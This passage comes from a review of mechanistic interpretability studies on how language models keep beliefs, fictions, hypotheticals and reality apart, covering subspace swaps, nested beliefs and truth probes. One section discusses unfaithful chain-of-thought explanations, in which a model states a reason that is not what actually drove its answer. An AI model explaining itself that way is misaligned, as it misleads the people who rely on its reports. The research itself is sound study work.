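| Belief | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Hypothetical | 0.33 | 0.86 |
| Painting | 0.64 | 0.51 |

All six results are far above the random baseline of 0, and in each context the two subspaces have three related directions. But only three of the six would pass the researchers' 0.7 threshold for transfer between builders. The lowest value, 0.33, means a subspace learned from asserted hypotheticals gives a third as much control as one learned from derived hypotheticals.

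On Mistral-Small-24B, transfer for hypotheticals was about equal in both directions. The researchers therefore don't take the imbalance on the other model as evidence that models treat inferred hypotheticals in a special way. They claim only that the asserted and derived forms overlap, which they found for hypotheticals and paintings on both models.

They also trained subspaces on beliefs and tested them on paintings, with the colours in each either asserted or derived. Transfer averaged 0.88 when both colours were asserted or both were derived, and 0.72 when one was asserted and the other derived. Almost all of this difference came from the subspace trained on derived beliefs, which scored 0.996 on derived colours in paintings. Subspaces trained on asserted colours did about equally well on both kinds, at 0.77 and 0.75.

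In this model, whether the model derived a colour or was told it can matter more than which context the colour belongs to. A derived belief controls a derived painting almost perfectly, while an asserted painting gives only 0.64 on a derived painting. This may be because deriving a value leaves the same trace in every context. The result comes from a single model, though. Because the swap acts where the colour is stored, it is evidence that contexts share a way of storing colours, but it doesn't show how the model chooses whose colour to give.

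### Builders group by meaning, or perhaps by wording

Some pairs of contexts are more alike than others. The researchers grouped the contexts into four classes of their own: attitude reports, modals, times and fictions. They trained a probe to tell one context, such as a painting, from reality, and tested whether it could tell another, such as a movie, from reality. Across the three models, accuracy was 0.89 to 0.92 when both contexts came from the same class and 0.53 to 0.76 when they came from different classes.

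Steele and colleagues write on their page about the main study that builders transfer "a little better" within their class than across classes. The measured difference is larger. Guessing between two equally common contexts gives an accuracy of 0.5, so an accuracy of 0.53 means that almost nothing transferred. Yet contexts that look separate when probed still respond to one another's subspaces in the swaps. They could share the few directions that matter for the answer and differ in many others.

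The researchers interpret the grouping as semantic, and the classes do match the ones linguists use. But contexts of the same class also tend to be worded similarly. In the Mental Spaces Corpus, which contains related texts, the fictional examples read "In the painting, the girl is blue", "In the dream, the cat is red" and "In the movie, the book is brown". Only one word in each sentence marks the context. Hypotheticals instead use "would be", and sentences about the past use the past tense. A probe trained on paintings might therefore succeed on movies because it detects the sentence pattern "In the … , the … is".

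Using several wordings for each builder would test this if some wordings appeared in more than one class. For example, "The painter made the cup green", "The director made the cup green" and "The storm made the cup green" share a pattern, but the last describes reality. Steele and colleagues varied the wording in another experiment, but it measured how well probes could read the colours, not how the contexts group.

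The sample of contexts is also small. Nine builders make 36 pairs, but only six of these match two builders from the same class. Three of the six are fictional, and the other classes contribute one each. The average of about 0.9 is consistent across models, but it gives little evidence about whether, for example, a modal such as "must" would group with "possibly".

### Belief has no special boundary

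On every model, probes transferred between belief and hypothetical contexts at least as well as they did on average between contexts from different classes. Formal semantics traditionally treats belief as the most distinctive context, so if the models followed that division, transfer between these two should have been especially poor.

The researchers argue that their test could have found a boundary around belief. It detected the differences between classes, which were 0.16 to 0.37, so it should also have detected a belief boundary of similar size. This argument is weaker for the model with the lowest scores. Transfer between ordinary classes is already 0.53 on that model, and guessing gives 0.5, so even a strong boundary around belief could barely lower the score, and the test could miss it.

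The swaps don't have this problem. Subspaces from other builders usually change around 80 or 90 per cent of answers and random ones change about a third, so belief had plenty of room to do worse. Instead, transfer between belief and the two modal builders was slightly above the ordinary average between classes, by 0.08 on Qwen, 0.03 on Pythia and 0.09 on Falcon3. This is the stronger evidence that belief is represented in the subspaces as one context among others, although it rests on a single belief builder.

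Steele and colleagues call the missing boundary "evidence, not proof", but also describe it as positive confirmation of Fauconnier's theory. His theory would lead us to expect a marker for belief to look like any other marker. A large drop for belief would have favoured the formal tradition instead.

The study confirms only the marker, however, because none of its texts contain two names for one object. If the model has a single operation for all contexts, the weak transfer from paintings also needs explaining, because pictures are among Fauconnier's standard examples.

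### A subspace that carries colours would transfer too

Every text in the transfer test has a colour as its answer. Suppose the learned subspace holds only that colour, such as green. Copying it from a donor text would then make the model answer "green" whether the target text was about a painting, a belief or yesterday, so transfer would be high even if the model had a separate marker for each context.

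The value slot transfers between belief and reality about as well as Pythia's subspaces do between builders. We would therefore expect high transfer from either a shared way of choosing the context or a shared way of storing the colour.

The colour-mismatch control can tell the two apart. For single contexts, the two studies report it for the following cases.

| Context | Models with a colour-mismatch control | Result |
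|---|---|---|
| Painting | Qwen2.5-3B, 7B and 14B | target's own colour; donor's colour at most 13 per cent |
| Belief and reality | three Qwen models, Mistral-7B, OLMo-2-7B | target's own colour; donor's colour never given |
| Hypothetical, "possibly", past, yesterday | none reported | |

The painting result helps because it includes Qwen2.5-3B, one of the models in the transfer test. The donor's colour also never appeared in the test with different wordings of the painting sentence. These controls make it unlikely that the painting subspace on that model just stores colour. Pythia and Falcon3 have no such control for any builder.

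To test the claim about a shared mechanism, a control must combine a mismatched colour with a change of builder, and none of the existing controls does. Such an experiment would apply a subspace learned from hypotheticals to beliefs. The target text could say that the cup is really red and that Anna believes it is blue, and the donor text that Ben believes a hat is brown. An answer of "blue" would mean that the directions learned from hypotheticals had carried a choice of context, "brown" that they had carried a colour, and "red" that the swap had no effect. The painting control shows that a subspace can select a context, and the transfer test shows that subspaces work across builders, but without this experiment it is still an inference that the part that transfers is the part that selects.

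Comparing the models gives another reason to be cautious about the index. Pythia has by far the best transfer but is the worst of the three at the task. On texts with one to four contexts, it did no better than guessing among four colours, so its high index is unlikely to come from an especially good mechanism for keeping contexts apart. The swap in Pythia takes place within the layers where attention heads write colours to the output. In Falcon3, which has the lowest index, the swap comes well before the colours reach the output. The models rank as we would expect if some of the transfer came from colours, but three models are too few to establish a pattern.

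### A switch that only leaves reality

Even a subspace that carries no colour might not choose among contexts. A swap copies a setting into the subspace. If all contexts share one subspace, it could have a different setting for reality, paintings, beliefs and so on, or it could have only two settings, "give the default" and "give the other one".

The transfer test can't distinguish these mechanisms, because each text describes reality and only one alternative. If the cup is red in reality and green in the painting, a signal that means only "not the default" is enough to produce green. The same signal would produce blue in a text where Anna believes the cup is blue, so it would transfer perfectly between paintings and beliefs without representing either.

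Some evidence supports this possibility. When a question named no context, the models in the companion study gave the real colour in 75 to 100 per cent of cases, so reality does act as a default. Belief and reality also had separate routers, and each had little effect on the other's function. To reconcile this separation with the transfer results, Steele and colleagues propose that non-real contexts share a mechanism with one another, while reality has its own. They leave open whether the routers for two non-real contexts, such as a painting and a belief, are also separate. If they are, the contexts would share only the mechanism for setting reality aside, not the one for selecting which context to use instead.

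A text in which the cup is red in reality, green in the painting and blue in Anna's belief could show whether the shared subspace can select a particular context or only signals "not the default". The test would replace the model's activations in that subspace with those from a donor text about another painting. If the subspace can select paintings, the model should answer "green". If it only signals "not the default", the model should not systematically favour green over blue, and its answer might depend on which clause came last. Repeating the swap with a donor text about a belief should change the answer to "blue" in the first case and leave it unchanged in the second.

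A two-way switch can't fully explain how every model does this. Qwen2.5-3B was right at least 85 per cent of the time in the texts with up to four coexisting contexts, so it must have some way to tell the alternatives apart. *Is This Just Fantasy?* (2025), by another group, also suggests that models represent more than a contrast between real and unreal. It found that they represent the differences between sentences about reality, hypothetical scenarios and inconceivable things better than earlier research had implied. But those categories concern how plausible an event is, and a green cup in a painting is as plausible as a green cup in a belief.

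Probes also find differences between the contexts, but the information that separates them might lie outside the subspace that transfers. The model could use a shared signal to avoid the real-world answer and something else, such as a lookback to the word "painting", to find the right alternative. This partial sharing would fit the finding that the heads that write the colours differ between contexts.

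### The layer and the size of the models

On Qwen2.5-3B, the transfer test again uses layer 34, just after the layers that write colours to the output, so both colours have probably already reached the vector. The painting control indicates that the swap still moves the model to the target's own colour. The swap may do this by shifting the balance between two candidates already present. That would be a choice of context in some sense, but it would not be a router in the natural sense of an instruction to go back and fetch a particular colour.

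Testing more layers would help show whether contexts share a mechanism earlier in Qwen, when the model still has to find the colour. Steele and colleagues ran the transfer test at one layer per model, fixed in advance, which kept them from picking the layer with the best transfer. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026), which uses DAS to compare sentence constructions across languages, measures the effect at several positions and takes the strongest result over all layers.

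The size of the models is a separate problem. The companion study concludes that Qwen2.5-3B cannot keep a belief separate from a conflicting reality, yet the main study uses that model and two others of about the same size to show that belief shares a mechanism with other contexts.

The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because the transfer test measures whether a swap changes the answer, and a swap can do that even in a model that rarely gives the right answer unaided. But a subspace that can push a small model toward Anna's colour is weaker evidence about belief when the model doesn't reliably use that colour to answer questions about her.

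The transfer test stops at 3B, although Steele and colleagues had access to the internal states of larger models. They ran DAS on Qwen2.5-14B and Mistral-Small-24B for the experiments on asserted and derived colours, and on OLMo-2-7B for belief. They say they focus on small models because companies don't provide this access for the largest systems, but that doesn't explain the 3B limit. Running the cross-builder test on those three models would show whether contexts share a mechanism in models that demonstrably keep them apart.

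Such a replication would also need to show that the models use the shared subspace in normal operation. In a note on the method, *Interchange Interventions & DAS*, Steele warns that changing a learned subspace may change the output even if the subspace isn't on the path the model uses. A removal test supports the belief and reality routers, but there is no equivalent test for the past, for hypotheticals, or for a subspace learned on one builder and removed from texts about another.

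## Can models nest contexts and reason inside them?

The transfer tests did not show whether a model can pick out one non-real context among several or can only separate reality from everything else. Sentences that nest one context inside another are a harder test. "Alice used to believe the cup was blue" describes a past belief, and the text can add that she now believes it is red. Both colours belong to Alice's beliefs about the same cup, so a model can't distinguish them using a signal that means only "not reality".

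In their main study, Steele and colleagues predict that a nested context, such as a past belief, uses the same value slot as the context it builds on but has its own router. The model might instead treat a past belief like any other belief, with one router controlling the answers about both past and present beliefs. Or it might store the past belief in a separate format, so that a subspace that changes the present colour has no effect on the past one.

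### Four nested contexts

The researchers tested the prediction on four combinations, with the same two kinds of swap used for belief and reality. A swap at the colour's token tests whether the nested context and its base share a slot, and a swap at the question's last token tests whether they have separate routers. Before each swap, the model had to answer accurately without intervention.

| Nested context | Models | Slot transfer | Effect of the wrong router, in each direction | Accuracy without a swap |
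|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past belief | Qwen2.5-7B and 14B, OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 0.90 | 0.00 and 0.00 | 0.98 present, 0.83 past |
| Painting of a photograph | Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and one other family | 0.93 | 0.00 and 0.00 | 0.82–0.94 |
| Photograph of a painting | two families | 0.89 | 0.00 and 0.02 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Painting within a belief | Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, OLMo-2, Mistral-Small | 0.97 | 0.00 and 0.02 | above the required minimum |

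Both parts of the prediction held in all four cases. The slot transfer was far above the random floor of at most 0.03. Each router changed every answer to the colour of its own context and had almost no effect in the other router's place. The donor's colour never appeared, so the routers carried a choice of context.

The slot result is less surprising, since DAS trains this subspace only to change the colour. The router result is more informative, because a single signal for leaving reality could not select between a past and a present belief. However, the present belief may be the default in these texts, as reality is in others, so we don't yet know whether two contexts have separate routers when neither is the default.

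For past beliefs, the routers were separate on models from two families, but the researchers measured the slot transfer only on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. For the painting of a photograph, accuracy on the first prompt was below the required 0.80, so they revised the prompt before running the swaps. They did not count models that missed this threshold as evidence against the prediction, so the table includes only models and prompts that met it.

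Most of these models are instruction-tuned and all have at least 7 billion parameters, but the transfer tests between paintings, beliefs and hypotheticals used base models with about 3 billion. So no one has found both a mechanism shared across kinds of context and separate routers for nested contexts in the same model.

### What a nested router contains

The researchers say that the model "mints" a new router when a sentence builds a new context. This suggests that it combines a marker for belief with a marker for the past, but the experiment can't show that. DAS learns which directions turn an answer about Alice's present belief into one about her past belief. Whatever marks belief is the same in the donor and the target, so swapping it wouldn't change the answer, and the training selects only for the difference in time.

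Steele and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Training a router to tell two contexts apart necessarily isolates the difference between them, so the result shows that a separate router exists, but not whether it has distinct parts for "belief" and "past".

Researchers could test this by applying a router learned from simple texts, such as "Yesterday the cup was blue", to texts about past beliefs. If the router moved the answer from Alice's present belief to her past one, the model would be reusing a general marker for the past. If it had no effect, the nested context would have its own marker.

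The texts also state the nested colour outright, so a model can find blue by matching "used to believe" in the question with the same words in the text. It could treat the phrase as a single label, without working out how a past belief relates to a present one.

### The exception: what someone might believe

Before the swaps, the researchers tested models on a wider range of constructions. Capable models answered almost perfectly when the questions involved "used to believe", "once said", "the painting used to show" and "no longer believes". They did equally well on what one person believes about another's beliefs, and on what someone would believe if the lights were on.

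The models failed only on possibility. When one sentence said that someone believes the cup is red and another said that the same person might believe it is blue, the models gave blue as the possible belief in only 4 to 62 per cent of cases and red, the actual belief, in 40 to 96 per cent. Steele and colleagues conclude that the models merge the possible belief into the actual one instead of representing it in a separate context.

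The collapse may partly reflect what the words mean. In standard logics of possibility, whatever is actually the case is also possible, so someone who believes that the cup is red also might believe that it is red, and "red" is a defensible answer. The sentences are also odd together, because a speaker who says that a person "might believe" something usually doesn't know what that person believes, and here the belief has just been stated. A fairer test would leave the actual belief unstated or ask what other colour the person might have believed the cup to be.

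The main study's other modal builder, "possibly", behaved like an ordinary context in the transfer tests. But a model that responds to a swap could still prefer the actual colour without an intervention.

### What Anna thinks Ben thinks

A second-order belief is a belief about another person's belief. In their companion study, Steele and colleagues used texts in which Ben thinks a cup is blue, while Anna knows it is red. The model has to say what colour Anna thinks Ben believes the cup is, and the expected answer is blue. The clauses came in random order, and guessing randomly between the two colours would give an accuracy of 0.50.

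Without examples in the prompt, Qwen2.5-7B had an accuracy of 0.09. Such a low score means that it almost always gave the real colour rather than guessing. The instruction-tuned version of the same model scored 0.94. Base models of every size up to 32 billion parameters failed, as did instruction-tuned models below about 7 billion. The largest commercial models made no errors.

Results were less consistent on a second set of stories, in which one character puts an object somewhere and leaves, and another character moves it. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct again did well, scoring 0.97. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 0.88 on the first task to between 0.57 and 0.65, and its answers depended heavily on which location the text mentioned first. For models near this size, success on one type of story therefore doesn't guarantee success on another.

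Adding solved examples to the prompt hardly helped the base models, with accuracy at 0.11 for the 7B model and 0.37 for the 14B one. Both reached 1.00 when the prompt included a scaffold that led them through the reasoning. A shorter scaffold, with one step for Ben's belief and one for Anna's view of it, worked almost as well, at 0.99 and 1.00. Steele and colleagues infer that base models can represent second-order beliefs but don't do so without a cue.

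That inference is doubtful, because the right answer in these texts is always Ben's own belief. The first step of the scaffold already produces "blue", and the second only has to repeat it. Likewise, instruction tuning might teach a model to answer about the person named last and ignore "Anna thinks". The text also doesn't state that Anna knows what Ben thinks.

The same doubt applies to the evidence for a shared slot. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the only model tested, a subspace learned from first-order beliefs controlled second-order answers at 0.90, and transfer in the other direction was 1.00. But if the model answers the second-order question by looking up what Ben thinks, it is answering a first-order question both times, and high transfer is inevitable.

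A different text avoids this problem by using deception to make what Ben believes, what Anna thinks he believes and the real colour all different. Only the base version of Qwen2.5-14B, given solved examples, handled this text well enough for a swap experiment. Replacing its router for the first-order belief with the one for the second-order belief, or the reverse, had no effect, and the donor's colour did not appear. This is better evidence that nested beliefs have a separate marker, but it comes from one model, and the researchers present all their second-order results as preliminary.

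### Nested questions that don't need nesting

You, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Belief Nesting*, measured how often questions about nested beliefs have a simpler solution. For a question such as "What colour does Anna think Ben thinks the cup is?", they look at each successive part, first "Anna thinks" and then "Anna thinks Ben thinks". For each part j, they find the latest event that settles the answer and call it sⱼ. The effective order of a question with k believers is the number of different events among these,

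r = |{s₁, …, s_k}|.

Suppose Anna and Ben watch someone paint the cup blue. Ben leaves, Anna paints it red, and Ben sees this through a window without her noticing. The second painting determines what Anna thinks, and the first determines what she thinks Ben thinks, so the effective order is 2, as the wording suggests. The window removes another shortcut, because Anna and Ben both correctly believe that the cup is red and only the nested belief gives the answer "blue". If they had both watched a single painting and nothing else had happened, that one event would determine both beliefs and the effective order would be 1.

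Hi-ToM is a benchmark with questions about up to four nested beliefs. Only 2.5 per cent of its fourth-order questions had an effective order of 4, and in 85 per cent the right answer was the same as the answer to a shorter question or the object's real location. High scores on such a benchmark are therefore weak evidence that a model follows the whole chain of beliefs.

The researchers then wrote questions whose effective order always matched their wording. Four leading models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, answered them without extended reasoning. Their average accuracy was 73.5 per cent for first-order beliefs, 44.6 per cent for second-order and 20.0 per cent for fourth-order. Twenty human participants, who could not reread the stories, got 6.7 per cent of the fourth-order questions right. Much of the models' difficulty came from answering without extended reasoning. With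 it switched on, they averaged 60.5 per cent at fourth order, in a test that used only the prose versions of the stories.

You et al. studied where wrong answers come from in two open models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B. They stopped the tokens of the question and answer from attending to one paragraph of the story at a time, and measured how much less likely the model's original answer became. When the answer was right, hiding the paragraph that settled the full question lowered the answer's log probability by 16.7 on Gemma and 12.1 on Qwen3. A drop of 12 makes an answer about 160,000 times less likely. Hiding a random paragraph had almost no effect.

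Many wrong answers would have been correct for a shorter question. In these cases, hiding the paragraph that settled the full question had almost no effect (0.01 on Gemma and 0.13 on Qwen3). The paragraph with the largest effect was usually the one that settled the shorter question. So the models were relying on evidence for a simpler belief, rather than combining the right evidence badly.

On second-order questions, which ask what one person thinks another believes, most wrong answers gave the second person's own belief. In the texts by Steele et al., always giving that belief would earn a perfect score. When You et al. looked only at nested questions without such a shortcut, both open models were right about 10 per cent of the time, compared with 64 and 56 per cent on questions with one.

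The researchers also tested whether a model works through a nested question one person at a time. They took pairs of third-order questions that differed in one name and copied internal states between them. Information about the changed name moved straight to the final token, mostly without passing through the other names. This fits a single lookup with a combined label better than a chain of lookups, although You and colleagues say it does not rule out intermediate nested representations.

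They also raised accuracy by having a short program find the answer instead of the model. The model reads the story once and records who saw what and who knew about it, and the program uses those records to find the answer. Across the four leading models, accuracy on fourth-order questions was 70.3 per cent, compared with 48.3 per cent for the best prompting method. On a subset of 90 questions, the program made no errors when given correct records, so the remaining mistakes on that subset came from the model's records.

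### Reporting a colour and drawing a conclusion from it

In the main study, Steele and colleagues tested whether a model draws conclusions from the same colour it reports. Their texts give an object one colour and state a rule that blue or green things go to Anna and red or brown things go to Ben. The model then answers either what colour the object is or who gets it. Qwen2.5-3B always applied the rule correctly.

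If the model used the same stored colour to report the colour and to infer the recipient, changing it from blue to red should also change the recipient from Anna to Ben. The researchers used DAS to learn one subspace that controls the reported colour and another that controls the inferred recipient, then measured how intervening on each subspace affected both answers.

| Model | Subspace trained on | Colour changed | Conclusion changed |
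|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | colour | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | conclusion | 0.32 | 1.00 |
| Falcon3-3B | colour | 1.00 | 0.49 |
| Falcon3-3B | conclusion | 0.29 | 1.00 |

On Qwen, a swap could make the model report red without changing its conclusion that the object goes to Anna. The two were less separate on Falcon3, where changing the reported colour also changed the conclusion about half the time. Pythia-2.8b could barely apply the rule at all, so its results can't be interpreted.

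The zero in the first row is the most striking result, because the colour alone determines the recipient. The 0.32 below it is less informative, because changing the conclusion only requires moving between two groups of colours, and a subspace can carry the group without carrying the exact colour.

Steele and colleagues interpret the two subspaces as holding the value the model reports and the value it reasons with. But the second subspace might instead hold the conclusion itself. A model that has already read the rule could compute "goes to Anna" as soon as it reaches "blue", and store both the colour and the conclusion at that token. Changing the colour afterwards would not change the conclusion, because the model would already have computed it. It would be unsurprising if a fact and a conclusion drawn from it occupied different directions.

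A second rule would help decide between these readings. Suppose the text also says that blue or red things go upstairs and green or brown things go downstairs. If the conclusion subspace holds a colour for use in reasoning, swapping its contents should change the answers under both rules. If it holds only the recipient, the swap should change who gets the object but not which floor it goes to. The researchers say the work needs to go beyond one rule to exclude the possibility that the result comes from this particular template.

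Each test was run only once, and the support offered for the result is its repetition on Falcon3 and the angles between the subspaces. The average cosine was 0.11 on Qwen and 0.17 on Falcon3, so the subspaces overlap little. But low overlap doesn't guarantee separate functions, as the subspaces for asserted and derived beliefs showed.

The texts contain only one context, so the experiment doesn't involve a router. The experiment therefore can't show whether a model that represents the cup as red in reality and green in a painting would apply the sorting rule correctly inside the painting.

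### Does this explain unfaithful explanations?

Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Behavioural studies have found that these steps don't always reflect how the model reached its answer. For example, a model might choose an option because of a hint in the prompt and then give a different reason for the choice. Steele and colleagues argue that their result identifies a cause of this mismatch inside the model, because changing the reported value can leave the value used in reasoning unchanged.

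The comparison with unfaithful explanations is suggestive, but the experiment doesn't test them directly, because its models give one-word answers without explaining them. Qwen's reported colour and its conclusion also disagree only when researchers make a swap. An account of unfaithful explanations would have to show that this kind of disagreement occurs in ordinary use, and that the explanation draws on one of the two subspaces while the answer draws on the other.

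Unlike an internal state, a written explanation becomes part of the text. Once a model has written "the cup is red", later tokens can attend to those words, so the explanation may influence the answer even if the two began in different subspaces. The result comes from one rule and one run on each of two small models. It shows that a reported value and a conclusion can be separable, but not why explanations go wrong.

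### Storing colours is easier than deriving them

Larger models are also worse at deriving a value than at retrieving one. In one behavioural test, Steele and colleagues assigned each of up to eight objects one colour in reality and another in a painting, for up to 16 colours in all. When the text stated every colour, GPT-4.1, versions of Claude and Gemini, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama made no mistakes.

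In a second version, the models had to derive the colours in the painting from a rule. With eight objects, the stronger models scored between 0.90 and 1.00, but an 8-billion-parameter Llama scored 0.31. According to the researchers, smaller models can remember stated colours and still fail to derive colours from a rule.

Adding contexts to a single object, up to four, had no comparable effect. Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy stayed high, and Falcon3-3B's was lower but steady. The researchers think this suggests that contexts work differently from bindings between objects and properties, where accuracy falls as objects are added. But four contexts may be too few to show a decline, since the strongest models handled 16 stated colours without error.

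The researchers connect the difference between stated and derived colours to the two subspaces in the sorting experiment. A simpler explanation is that applying a rule eight times is more work than finding eight words. Qwen2.5-3B, one of the smallest models in the study, applied the sorting rule perfectly to a single object. The researchers could test the connection by swapping the conclusion subspace in a model that derives some painted colours correctly and others incorrectly.

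### Counterfactuals that a model has to compute

The main study's hypothetical texts say what colour the cup would be, so the model only has to retrieve it. Many real counterfactual questions don't supply the answer, so a reasoner has to keep some facts, change one and work out the consequences. Miller, Schölkopf and Guo (2025), in *Counterfactual reasoning*, studied this kind of reasoning in networks they trained from scratch on numbers.

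Each prompt contains pairs of numbers that follow

y = βx + u,

where the slope β is the same for every pair in the prompt and the noise u differs from pair to pair. The prompt then picks out one pair and asks what y would have been if x had been x′. The network has to infer the noise in the original pair, replace x with x′ and predict the new value:

y′ = βx′ + u = y + β(x′ − x).

If the slope is 2 and the original pair is (3, 7), the noise is 7 − 2 × 3 = 1. The counterfactual has to keep that noise, so with x′ = 5 the answer is 2 × 5 + 1 = 11. A new pair with x = 5 could have any noise.

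Miller and colleagues show that the same approach works for other formulas, as long as x and y together determine the noise u. If two values of u could have produced the same observation, the counterfactual would have no single answer.

A small GPT-2-style transformer learned the task to near the best possible accuracy. Versions without feed-forward parts also learned it, though less well. A version without attention could do no better than always guessing the average, because only attention moves information between tokens in a transformer. But two older recurrent designs, which read a sequence one step at a time without attention, performed about as well when the prompt contained many examples.

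Depth also mattered. A transformer with eight attention heads did better with one head in each of eight layers than with all eight in one layer. The one-layer version did no better with 50 examples than with one, which suggests that it could not infer the slope from them. The task seems to need several sequential steps, as the lookbacks in belief stories do.

The conference version of *Counterfactual reasoning* adds evidence from inside the network. The hidden quantity the network must infer from the examples lies along a direction in the residual stream. Attention heads that the researchers call noise abduction heads are central to carrying the noise over from the original pair. In *Causal Discovery and Inference Through Next-Token Prediction*, Butkus and Kriegeskorte (2025) decoded a network's internal model of cause and effect from its residual stream and altered it, with predictable effects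 on the output.

A router that only selects among stored values could not solve this task, because the answer isn't in the prompt. The network has to keep the counterfactual separate from the facts while using the facts to compute it. This resembles Fauconnier's idea that a new mental space inherits whatever the text doesn't override, such as the handle of a painted cup. But Miller and colleagues trained their networks only for this task, so their results show only that a transformer can learn such a computation. A language model may not perform it when someone asks what would have happened.

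## Is "reality" what the text says or what the model has learned?

In the texts about cups and hats, "reality" means whatever the text asserts. No model learned in training that this cup is red, so a model that answers "red" is using a sentence it has just read. The answer to "What is the capital of France?" comes instead from facts the model learned in training.

What a text says can conflict with what the model has learned. Suppose a text says that bananas are blue in reality and yellow in a painting. Asked for their real colour, a model that follows the text should answer blue, while a model that relies on its training will answer yellow, which is also the painting's colour. The reality router that Steele and colleagues found could select the clause that the text marks as real, or it could direct the model to what it has learned about the world. Texts about cups can't distinguish these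 possibilities, because cups have no usual colour.

### Directions that separate true statements from false ones

Research on learned facts has mostly looked for truth directions, which are directions in a model's internal state along which statements it treats as true and false separate. In 2022 Burns and colleagues introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), a way to find one without telling the probe which statements are true. It uses pairs made of a statement and its negation, with vectors x⁺ and x⁻. The probe p gives each a probability of being true, and training minimises the average over all pairs of

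[1 − p(x⁺) − p(x⁻)]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that always gave 0.5 would meet that condition, so the second term penalizes uncertainty. The penalty is 0.25 for probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, but only 0.01 for 0.9 and 0.1.

In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Marks and Tegmark studied models' internal states using simple statements labelled true or false, such as "The city of Paris is in France". One of their methods finds a direction for truth by subtracting the average vector for false statements from the average for true ones. They found that larger models represented truth more abstractly, in a way that carried over between topics and sentence structures. Shifting the internal state along such a direction could also make a model more likely to label a false statement true.

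A model trained only to predict text has no obvious reason to represent truth. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) propose that it learns to do so because true statements tend to occur near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. They trained a one-layer transformer on artificial data with this pattern. The model memorised individual facts within a few training steps but took much longer to learn to separate true from false, which improved its predictions. If large models learn truth directions for the same reason, these directions should respond to the surrounding text.

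In 2023, the philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann found that the probes of Burns and colleagues, and those of an earlier study, failed on negated statements, even when the training data included negations. They also objected that CCS rewards only coherence. A probe could satisfy it by tracking whether most people believe a statement, because that also tends to reverse when the statement is negated. Farquhar and colleagues objected the same year that such a probe might track the beliefs of a person mentioned in the text. In a text about Anna and a cup, "true according to Anna" would satisfy CCS as well as "true" does.

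The problem with negation depends on the layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The probes were almost perfect on plain statements about cities from layer 4 onwards. But between layers 4 and 10 they ranked negated statements almost exactly the wrong way round, and they handled these well only from the middle layers. Asking the model to judge whether a statement was correct also changed the truth direction. Poulis and colleagues also cite Ying and colleagues, who found that probes generalise less well between empirical, logical and fictional truth. A direction learned from geography may therefore be a poor guide to what is true in a story.

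### How a premise changes what counts as true

In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) tested whether truth directions follow the text or the model's own knowledge. They gave models a premise and then a statement that the premise supported or contradicted. In an example from a set of texts on school science, the premise states that New York is in the northern hemisphere, and the probe then rates the statement that its days are shortest in June.

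On Llama2-7b, a probe trained without premises gave these statements an average probability of 0.50 when no premise came first. A supporting premise raised this to 0.78, and a contradicting one lowered it to 0.24, so the direction responds to context even when researchers find it using isolated statements. However, an unrelated premise, which should make no difference, shifted the probability about 90 per cent as much as the relevant one, and a premise of random characters had about the same effect. Training the probe on texts with premises reduced these errors but did not remove them.

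A model can accept whatever the text asserts about a premise, or it can rely on its own assessment and ignore whether the text calls the premise correct or incorrect. Schouten and colleagues found signs of both. In the later layers of OLMo-7B, instruction-tuning made the probe's output depend more on what the text asserted. The researchers suggest that an instruction-tuned model is more likely to represent earlier assertions as true, even when they conflict with its own assessment.

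A second set of texts described pictures that the model could not see. A probe trained with premises gave supported statements a probability of 0.90 when the text called the description correct, and still 0.81 when the text called it incorrect. The dataset's labels are partly predictable from the second sentence alone, a known flaw that may explain part of this result.

Schouten and colleagues also intervened on Llama2-13b by moving the vectors of affirmed premises towards "false" in layers 8 to 14, then applied the probe to the statement that followed. The probe's probability for supported statements fell by up to about ten percentage points, and its probability for contradicted statements rose. A premise's position along the direction therefore influences how the model represents later statements, but the experiment measured the probe's output and not the model's answers.

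### One axis can't select among several contexts

The cup in the earlier example is red in reality, green in a painting and blue in Anna's belief. A truth direction should place "The cup is red" at the true end and "The cup is green" and "The cup is blue" at the false end, but it can't show that green belongs to the painting and blue to Anna's belief. If each sentence names its context, as in "In the painting the cup is green", all three are true and belong at the true end. Either way, the direction doesn't contain the information the model needs to choose the right colour for each context.

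A single direction could in principle hold a different value for each context, but training a true-or-false probe doesn't encourage this. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that such probes often confidently classified statements that were neither true nor false as one or the other. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) treats statements about well-known fiction, and about things made up for the study, as neither true nor false.

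Truth probes also usually read a complete statement, whereas the reality router acts before the model has given a colour. The truth direction and the router could still be connected if the model completes "In fact the cup is" by favouring the colour that would make the sentence true.

Removing the truth direction at the last token of the question would test this. If the router depends on that direction, accuracy about the real cup should fall while accuracy about Anna's belief stays the same, as happened when Steele and colleagues removed the reality router. A second test would swap in the belief router so that the model completes "The cup is" with "blue", the color Anna believes it is, then check whether a truth probe rates "blue" as true. Both tests would need to be repeated with texts like the one about blue bananas to find out whether the shared part follows the text or the learned fact.

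### What counts as factual can change during a conversation

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind followed a truth direction through long exchanges, mainly in Gemma 3 27B, an instruction-tuned model. They wrote yes-or-no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. "Yes" was the correct answer to half of them. They gave the model each question followed by "Yes" and, separately, by "No", and trained a probe to tell factual from non-factual answers using the vector at the answer word.

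They summarised the result as a margin. If φ(q, a) is the probe's score for answer a to question q, and a⁺ and a⁻ are the factual and non-factual answers, the margin is the sum over all questions of

φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻).

A positive margin means that the factual answers score higher overall, and a negative one means that the order has reversed.

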